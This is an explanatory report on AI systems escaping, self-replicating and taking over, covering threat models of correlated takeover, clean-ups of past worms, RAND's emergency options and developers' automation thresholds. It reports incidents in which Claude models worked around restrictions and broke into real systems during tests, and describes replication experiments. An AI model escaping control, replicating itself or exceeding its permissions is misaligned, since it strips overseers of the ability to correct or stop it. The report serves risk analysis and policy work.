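Whether change is too fast depends on how long people take to respond. Suppose a company needs 60 days to notice a fault, find its cause and correct every affected system. If a new successor appears once a year, the company will usually finish before the next one arrives. If one appears every ten days, six more generations will appear in those 60 days, and each may have the fault in a different form.

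Copying a model or lightly training it further already takes only hours. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, and it is uncertain whether such models will arrive ever faster. So the lack of time to respond is a more immediate problem with copies and slightly altered versions than with entirely new models.

Recovery is also harder when incidents happen close together. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines one AI agent escaping from a laboratory and replicating itself on servers in one country, and an unrelated agent later doing the same in another. If six months pass between the escapes, people may have regained full control of the first agent before the second starts replicating. If only a few days pass, they have to deal with both at once.

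### A higher price for stopping

People might know how to stop an AI system but decide not to because doing without it would cost too much. Suppose a company uses an AI system called Alder and believes there is a 1% chance that a fault in it will cause a loss of $2 billion, so the expected loss is $20 million. To find and correct the fault, the company would have to shut Alder down for 20 days. In Alder's first year, each day without it costs $50,000, so the company pays $1 million to have the fault fixed. Three years later, Alder runs the payment system, nobody else knows how to, and each day without it costs $5 million. Fixing the same fault would now cost $100 million, which is more than the expected loss, so the company leaves Alder running.

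Some people who build AI already show early signs of depending on it. One employee quoted in Anthropic's June 2026 essay had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". These are only two people's remarks, but they come from a company where Claude writes most of the code.

Even if the company depends on AI, it could replace a faulty Alder with an earlier version or a rented competitor's model, and lose some quality instead of the whole service. This would fail if the same fault affected all the available models, or if Alder had changed the payment system so much that no other model could run it. How disruptive it is to stop also depends on earlier choices. For example, a company that regularly practises working without its agents would face less disruption in an emergency.

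### A gap too large to close

Premise 5 depends on what Carlsmith calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all of humanity. People could not stop an AI system with this ability, so their safety would depend on what it did. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

| Form of advantage | What AI agents could do | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
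| Unilateral | One agent could take over alone | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to any one agent |
| Coordination | Several agents could take over by working together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents could displace people by seizing power separately within a short time | Harder, because preventing coordination is not enough |
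| Long-term correlation | Many agents could displace people by seizing power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each case before too many build up |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI agent could ever take over alone, and he considers this achievable in principle. He is more worried about groups of agents. People might need an equally capable AI defender to protect a network against a highly capable AI hacker, and another AI system to supervise an AI assistant whose work they cannot follow. The systems that keep each agent in check could then defeat people if they all joined together. Carlsmith thinks this situation is likely to arise eventually if AI development continues unabated, though tools that are not agents, and defences that require far fewer resources than attacks, could help avoid it.

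Self-replication could make a correlated failure more likely. If Alder's 500 copies have the same weights and instructions, they may all react the same way to an event without communicating. Carlsmith gives the example of a war or natural disaster, which could make an attempt to seize power more promising for many agents at once.

This premise has the least evidence behind it. The copies in the Palisade experiment usually took control of their targets, but those servers were deliberately vulnerable, and few of the copies produced another working copy. A system running outside its developer's company would also have far less compute than the companies it was competing against. A successor inside a developer could start from a much stronger position. But to prevent all later attempts at recovery from succeeding, it would have to be too powerful for people to overcome even with all the other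 AI systems they control, which takes more than being better than its parent.

### Persistence without catastrophe

If nobody could eliminate 9,000 copies, recovery would have failed, but the problem could still be minor. If the copies were of Alder before it developed its fault, they might spend their time repairing software on other people's computers. Somebody would have to pay about $430,000 a day for their chips, at $48 per copy, but people would have lost control only of the machines running the copies.

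People might also regain full control of an AI system but be unable to undo the damage it did. For example, a single agent with access to a hospital's records could destroy them and their backups in an hour. An engineer might then switch the agent off, but the records would be gone.

To cause a catastrophe, surviving copies would also have to do harm on a large scale, have the resources to keep doing it, and withstand people's efforts to limit the damage. Critics of the argument give several reasons to doubt that old copies could do all this.

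If people control the newest models, an escaped system becomes weaker relative to those models every month. For example, if a copy of Claude Opus 3 had escaped in March 2024, defenders two years later could have used Claude Opus 4.6, which managed tasks about 180 times as long as Opus 3 could.

The argument that escaped systems would fall behind newer ones is a strong reply to the fear of identical copies, but it works less well for successors. An escaped agent could download a newer open-weight model, give it the old instructions and leave its own outdated weights behind. Even an old model could do some kinds of harm, such as breaking into a machine that nobody has updated. Escaped systems would also fall behind only while people kept building more capable ones, each of which might itself go wrong. If people paused development to be safe, escaped systems would stop falling behind.

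Hardware failure would eventually eliminate copies that could no longer spread to new machines. If a fifth of the machines failed each year and no copy moved, about a third of the copies would be left after five years. But hardware failure would not eliminate copies that kept spreading, because losing a fifth of the machines each year adds only about 0.0006 to the daily removal rate, compared with the 0.1 that people contribute in the example.

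However, a harmless population of agents might not stay harmless. Carlsmith describes how people could lose control gradually, as agents escape one after another and people fail to contain enough of them. No single escape would be decisive, and the agents might compete with each other. Persistence would matter in that case because it would let uncontained agents accumulate.

### Is there only one try?

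In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people will get only one real chance to build a superintelligence, an AI system vastly smarter than humanity. He does not call any of the difficulties impossible to solve given 100 years, but he thinks people will have to rely on untested ideas on the "first critical try", the first time that a failure would be fatal.

Yudkowsky gave his fullest statement four years later in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which compares the problem to launching a space probe that engineers cannot reach to repair. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, engineers sent an update to correct a battery problem. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact, so it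 could not send a correction.

A second example, the loss of Mars Observer, shows the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those 11 months. Yudkowsky argues that AI tests have the same weakness, but worse. People can safely experiment only on a system that could not kill them if it turned against them, but they most need to know how a system that could kill them would behave. Such a system may also recognise that it has this ability.

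Yudkowsky does not think that a takeover must be instantaneous or that people can learn nothing from earlier systems, though critics often attribute both claims to him. France had learned a great deal from the First World War before it built the Maginot Line, and its generals expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest. The invasion unfolded step by step, but German troops came through faster than the French could respond, and France had no chance to rebuild its defences.

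#### What the critics dispute

Carlsmith accepts that a first critical try may exist, but he argues that this alone should not worry anyone. Sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because a drinker who swallowed deadly poison could not learn from the mistake. People still drink because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at a very difficult task the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough, as they did for the moon landing. They might also catch AI systems in failed attempts to take over and learn from those.

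The dispute is therefore about how much people can learn from weaker systems. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks says that each level of AI ability carries some chance of a catastrophe from which people could not recover, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance. Such work includes testing safety methods, strengthening the world's defences and getting the weaker systems to help with the research. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has not explained why it should achieve so little.

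In a hypothetical case where the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe is 10% at each level, people get through ten levels only 35% of the time. If what they learn at each level halves the risk at the next, that rises to 81%.

Nobody has measured how well lessons from AI systems that couldn't take over apply to one that could. One writer in an exchange under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that the two situations are obviously very different, because only a system that expects to win has an incentive to defect. The same writer admits that the disagreement may come down to "a brute difference in intuition". Yudkowsky's historical examples don't settle the question, because he chose them for being failures. They show that careful people can fail after extensive testing, but not how often that happens.

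Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that even if the first superintelligence is well disposed towards people, it may go on improving. It or its successors would then have to build well-disposed successors every time, long after people had stopped contributing. On that view, one success would not be enough unless the first system was much better than people at making its successors safe.

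### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a less extreme version of the same problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land when nobody could undo the damage. If people preserve the land, they can still develop it later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. People choose in the first period, learn the true benefits at the start of the second, and can then develop the land if they preserved it.

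The same reasoning applies to letting AI systems build and release successors without human approval, if nobody could reverse that decision. Suppose that there is an 80% chance that the successors will be safe and bring $100 billion in benefits from the second year on, and a 20% chance that they will do $200 billion of damage. Allowing them now is worth $40 billion on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200). If a year of research would reveal whether they are safe, people could wait and allow them only after good news. That is worth $80 billion (0.8 × 100). The difference is the option value:

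option value = average of the best choice after learning − best average without learning = $80 billion − $40 billion = $40 billion

Fisher shows that this difference can never be negative. People should wait unless going ahead would bring more than $40 billion of benefits in the first year. A conventional cost-benefit calculation doesn't account for this, and its positive average of $40 billion would favor going ahead.

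The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and an opportunity to learn more. The third is the most doubtful for AI. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Some knowledge about AI does arrive that way, as researchers study existing models. But building a more capable system may be the only way to learn how it behaves. If people would learn nothing by waiting a year, the option value in the example falls to zero.

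It may also be better to pause for safety research later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause of fixed length and varies when developers take it. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from them may stay useful for longer. But if developers wait, people face the earlier dangers without that knowledge. If research is equally productive at all times and its results stay fully useful for later models, pausing early is best.

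#### The cost of delay

The effects of delay can be irreversible too. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy that work in opposite directions. People cannot quickly remove pollution that has already built up, which is a reason to act early in case it turns out to be worse than expected. They also cannot recover the money they spend on equipment to reduce pollution, which is a reason to wait before regulating in case the pollution turns out to be less harmful.

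Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger. In several of the climate models that Pindyck reviews, the best early policies were weaker when catastrophes were left out. In models with a catastrophe, the best policies were stricter if its likelihood rose steeply with the amount of pollution. In one of these models, people knew that a disaster would occur above some level of pollution but not what that level was, and the best policy was to keep pollution within a fixed range. The problem would be similar if recovery became impossible above some unknown level of AI ability. Pindyck cautions that these studies largely assumed the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence, and the catastrophe in the AI example is also assumed.

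The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence would itself cost a great many lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as:

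(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

In Bostrom's model, when safety improves with time, the best delay before launch is usually no more than a few years. The delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the initial risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch. The model counts only the interests of people who are already alive, not those of the future generations that extinction would prevent. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls such arguments for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

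Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Anthropic similarly argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. People could study the actual system during that pause, which answers part of Hanemann's objection. But if the system copied itself to machines outside the laboratory, people could no longer choose whether to release it.

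## What could people do to regain control?

People could remove an AI system by switching off or wiping every machine they found it on, but finding all the machines would be much harder. Emergency measures that don't depend on finding the machines, such as shutting down the internet, would do great damage and might still fail. No such clean-up is known for an AI system, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary programs that copied themselves.

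### Three earlier clean-ups

On 2 November 1988, a program now known as the Morris worm began to spread across the internet. It copied itself repeatedly onto the same machines until they slowed down or stopped. Within hours, it had infected up to 6,000 of the slightly more than 60,000 computers on the network, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage, but a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

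The clean-up was quick because the worm stopped people from working, and many of them were computer specialists. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an account from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how a group there analyzed the program while others across the country did the same. Within about a day, teams at Berkeley and Purdue had published ways to stop it. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which made it harder for the instructions to reach them.

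Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, was much harder to remove. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A year after its release, between 5 million and 13 million computers had one of its early versions, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. One security company put the peak at 15 million, which other researchers thought too high.

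Each computer infected with Conficker used a formula to generate 250 web addresses a day and checked them all for new instructions. Conficker's author had to register only one of these addresses to control the infected computers. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group, worked out the formula, and registered or blocked the addresses in advance. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to prepare. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reports that by November 2009 the group had more than 300 member organisations, and 110 operators of domains such as .com were receiving lists of addresses to block.

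The blocking largely worked. Small errors in March 2009 let the author update part of the network, but the attackers did little more than sell fake antivirus software before abandoning the network. The working group considered the clean-up its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. In the median country, the number of infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, removing 99% of them would take about ten years.

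Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers with infected computers. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that those with such centres removed the Conficker worm no faster than the others. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Unlike the Morris worm, Conficker used little of a computer's power, so the computer's owner had little reason to act. It also turned off Windows updates and blocked the websites that offered removal tools.

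Emotet shows how a network can return after a successful clean-up. It spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its control servers. They then used its update system to send infected computers a program that deleted it in April. But police had not caught everyone behind Emotet, and by November it was spreading again with help from another criminal network, TrickBot.

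### How an AI system would differ

These programs ran on ordinary computers, whereas an AI copy needs scarce chips whose owners are more likely to notice it, so removing it should be faster than removing Conficker was. This advantage will shrink if capable models come to run on household devices, as Zhou and Freeman's experiments suggest they might. Removal would then depend on the kind of people who ignored warnings about Conficker.

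The Conficker group could neutralise millions of machines without cleaning them, because the worm depended on instructions from its author. An AI copy that carries its own weights doesn't need such instructions, so blocking web addresses would not stop it, though doing so might keep the copies from coordinating. An agent that rents a model from a company is more like Conficker or Emotet, because the company can cut it off.

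An AI system can also adapt without waiting for a human to update it. Conficker's author released five versions in less than five months, but each version behaved much the same everywhere, so one removal tool could serve many machines. Palisade's agents, by contrast, chose different methods on different runs. Emotet's return suggests that removing every copy may not be enough. If a faulty agent ran on an open-weight model, anyone who still had its instructions could start it again.

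### How long it takes to notice

Recovery starts with somebody noticing the fault, which can take a long time even when a model runs on its developer's own servers. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Part of that delay may have been in reporting, so Anthropic may have noticed the tip sooner.

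*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes other unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

More serious incidents had come to light that summer. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted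 evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models too.

None of these incidents involved a system building a successor. Anthropic could also stop its models at any time, because they ran on its own servers.

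Intruders who try to hide can stay undetected for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly keep activity records for only 90 days, so by then they may have no record of how the intruders got in.

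If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median time to discovery of 14 days means people discover about 5% of the remaining intrusions each day, and a median of 122 days means they discover about 0.6%. If people removed copies as soon as they discovered them, the epidemic model implies that the copies could persist if each made one new copy every 20 days at the higher discovery rate, or every six months at the lower one. Mandiant's figures leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovers, so the true discovery rates could be lower, though they could be higher for copies running on expensive chips.

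### Switching off, patching and locking out

Cloud providers and chip owners can act most directly. They can stop a machine, wipe its storage and close the account that rented it, usually within minutes. They can also disconnect a whole group of machines or cut their power. These measures work on any copy of the AI they can identify, however it got there, but may also disrupt service for many innocent customers.

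Suppose a provider is running a million jobs, 100 of which are stray copies. An automatic check catches 99% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs. It flags 99 copies and about 10,000 legitimate jobs, so only about one in 100 flagged jobs is a copy. Stopping every flagged job would remove nearly every copy but interrupt thousands of customers. The provider could instead ask customers whether they recognise their jobs, which is slower but does less harm. This would expose a copy on a stolen machine, but not one that had opened its own account.

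Patching a security flaw takes little effort on each machine, but reaching every machine is slow, and a patch doesn't remove copies that are already inside. The patch may also come too late. Kutscher reports that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out. An agent that can find several kinds of flaw, as Palisade's agents did, may also find another way in. Asghari and colleagues recommend installing security updates by default, even on unlicensed copies of software, because infections were far more common in countries where people used a lot of pirated software.

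Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords, keys and access tokens that a system uses. This can immediately stop an agent that depends on a rented model or a cloud account, and it keeps copies from logging in to more machines with stolen passwords. Legitimate programs that use the same credentials also stop working until somebody replaces the credentials. Revocation is less useful once a copy has full control of a machine, because the copy can create new accounts, as human attackers already do when they create administrator accounts that survive routine password changes.

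A company also needs a safe backup to restore. Ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, now often destroy the backups too. Kutscher advises companies to keep backups outside their normal login system, in storage that nobody can alter. An AI developer could protect earlier versions of its model's weights in the same way, so that a faulty model with access to the company's network could not delete the version needed to replace it.

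### RAND's options for a worldwide emergency

These measures work on one machine or account at a time. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three options for the United States acting alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

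#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics below. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, the United States would need about 150 explosions, with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover.

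Even then, the chips might survive. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers, leaving people without electricity while they tried to deal with any surviving copies of the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met.

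#### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI system to spread and coordinate. The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks, which would make most of the internet unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might set up other routes.

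Another target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Its top level consists of 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which are headquartered in US territory. Shutting down these servers might be feasible, but other computers keep copies of the address records, so many websites would remain reachable for about a day. An AI system could also store the numerical addresses and do without the names.

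People could instead disconnect the physical links. Disabling important groups of undersea cables and the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, would probably disrupt most traffic. But some traffic would continue through satellites, private cables and the remaining exchange points, of which there are more than 1,000 in total.

None of these methods would delete any copies. People would have to do that afterwards, without the internet to help them coordinate, and the Morris worm showed that disconnection can delay a fix. Banks, emergency services and factories would also lose connections they rely on.

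#### AI systems that hunt the rogue one

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool that could spread from machine to machine to fight a rogue system. "Digital vermin" would use up the computing power the rogue system needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue system and delete it. Both tools would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, but nobody has built either tool.

A hunter would have to break into machines and defeat an opponent that adapts, while remaining under human control. These requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it too weak to defeat the rogue system. People could lose control of the hunter as well. Its main advantage is that it could use entire data centres, while the rogue system would have to find chips wherever it could.

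Vermeer concludes that the existing technical options are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide, so prevention is essential, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. The AI tools look more promising than the other options but remain highly speculative. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so its pessimistic conclusion doesn't apply to a few hundred copies on machines that people can identify.

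### Who would decide, and how soon?

A good technical response could still come too late if nobody knew who should order it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which warning signs matter most and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommend that developers agree in advance on how to escalate an incident, practise doing so, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. They also want governments to track computing resources, which would help investigators find the machines running the AI.

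California, New York and the European Union require companies to report incidents, but these laws solve only part of the problem. The Future Society, an AI policy group, points out that the United States has no federal plan for what should happen after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Some governments have begun to practise responding to AI emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency.

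In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an American exercise, participants advised the president on a worldwide cyberattack. They found they needed to know who was behind it before deciding how to deal with other countries. According to RAND's full report, they learned only after about a week that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In the epidemic model, if each copy made one new copy a day and people removed 10% a day, a single copy would become about 500 in that time. A government that wrongly blamed a rival could also lose the cooperation it needed to shut down machines abroad.

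### Copies and more capable successors

If investigators capture an identical copy of the AI, they can patch the flaws it exploits and test how it reacts to being cornered. What they learn may not apply to a more capable successor, which might be able to exploit flaws that nobody has patched.

| Response | Identical copies | A more capable successor |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for known files | Useful | Fails if the weights have changed |
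| Patching | Slows the spread | Weaker if it can find new flaws |
| Revoking credentials | Stops copies that rent a model or a machine | Stops it only if it has no other access |
| Switching off chips | Works on every copy people find | Still works if people can find it and control the power |
| Shutting down the internet | Slows the spread at enormous cost | Less effective if it can build other routes |
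| AI hunters | Plausible if people have stronger models | Doubtful if it is stronger than the hunter |

Switching off chips is the most reliable way to regain control because people don't have to outwit the system once they control its power supply. But a more capable system might be better at hiding, or might persuade the owner of a data centre to leave it running. People would therefore have the best chance against a successor still inside its developer's data centres, where the company owns the chips and can shut down every job. Such a shutdown would be expensive, but far cheaper than shutting down the internet.

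*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it argues for investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. Measures such as protected backups and power switches not connected to any network have to be in place before the system escapes.

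In the worst case that Vermeer considers, the system can survive without human maintainers. The copies in the experiments so far were far from able to do this. They ran on machines that needed people to supply electricity and replace broken parts, so people who knew where those machines were could still stop the copies.

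## What limits have developers and governments set, and can they be measured in time?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described a level of automated AI research at which they promise extra safeguards. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. None of these laws requires a person to approve a successor before an AI system builds it. Either kind of limit is reassuring only if somebody notices in time that a system is approaching it. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside readers of its policy disagreed about whether the company had already crossed its own threshold.

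### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely if the trend continues.

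Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, for a ninefold total gain. At twice the pace, the gain would be 81-fold (9²) rather than 18-fold. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's recent pace, 1.9 times the earlier rate, would correspond to a 65-fold gain in this example. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would correspond to gains of 27-fold to about 470-fold, a range that spans the threshold.

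OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also has two levels, one for acceleration and one for full automation.

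| Threshold | What reaches it | Promised response | Developer's stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff, or AI has doubled the pace of progress | Stronger security, logs of all AI development, published risk reports with outside review | Not reached (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher has the equivalent of a skilled engineer as an assistant | Safeguards before release | Not reached by GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) |
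| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast for several months | Safeguards during development, which halts until OpenAI has specified them | Not reached by GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress much faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
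| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security still, and the same review | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since those dates, so their stated positions are poor evidence about December 2026.

The thresholds also differ widely. A company progressing at twice its old pace would reach Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's first level, but would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test. OpenAI's test would also give late warning. At the pace it describes, a new generation might take four weeks, so about three would have appeared in the first three months.

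*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 online critique, objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that would be sufficient at the Critical level. It also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. OpenAI alone therefore judged whether its model had come near a level at which it would have to stop.

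#### What happens when a company reaches its threshold

Much of the promised response is security, which protects a model's weights from theft but doesn't stop the model from helping to train its successor inside the company. The promise most relevant to that case is Anthropic's plan to log every important step of its AI development and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. An agent that trained an altered model under a researcher's account would then leave a record, though possibly only another model would read it.

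Anthropic no longer promises to stop at the threshold in every case. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model at the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

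Both commitments depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, which usually keep their best models secret. If two companies are close and neither can see the other's safeguards, neither commitment applies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

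### Why replication stopped being a trigger

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own would trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company changed that threshold to a checkpoint, which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically change the safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that replication at the level it first considered did not justify the next set of safeguards. The same update added a threshold for AI research. The 2026 policy has no separate entry for replication.

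OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved replication to a list of "research" categories, alongside hiding abilities and evading safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI considers these areas poorly understood or hard to test. A risk can have its own thresholds only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

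Anthropic's reason is sound for a single copy, which is no more capable than the original, but less convincing for a large population of copies, where the difficulty is finding them all. OpenAI's reason has weakened since 2025, because RepliBench and the Palisade experiment have shown that researchers can measure many of the necessary skills. But the systems that have copied themselves most successfully in tests ran on open-weight models, mostly from Alibaba, so a replication threshold at either company would not cover them.

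Both companies also address the wider risk. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in important positions. Its example is a model that manipulates how its successors are trained or tampers with the evidence of their safety. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit the new laws in California and the EU.

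### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests were uninformative because Opus 4.6 scored too close to the maximum, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

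Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR examined this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. The question appeared in a table whose label referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have encouraged low answers. Anthropic also contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, although METR saw no sign that it had pressed them hard. One of the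 five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic in its original review for counting that person as a no.

Even without these faults, 16 people could not have settled the question. If the 15 who gave a clear answer were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all sincerely said no, as many as 18% of the researchers might still have said yes (at 95% confidence, because 0.82 to the 15th power is about 0.05). A larger sample would narrow that range but would not correct a mistake that researchers might share, and METR's earlier experiment with programmers had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work.

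METR's other main objection was to the question itself, because ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. If AI carried out all the experiments while people kept choosing the direction, no researcher's job would be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

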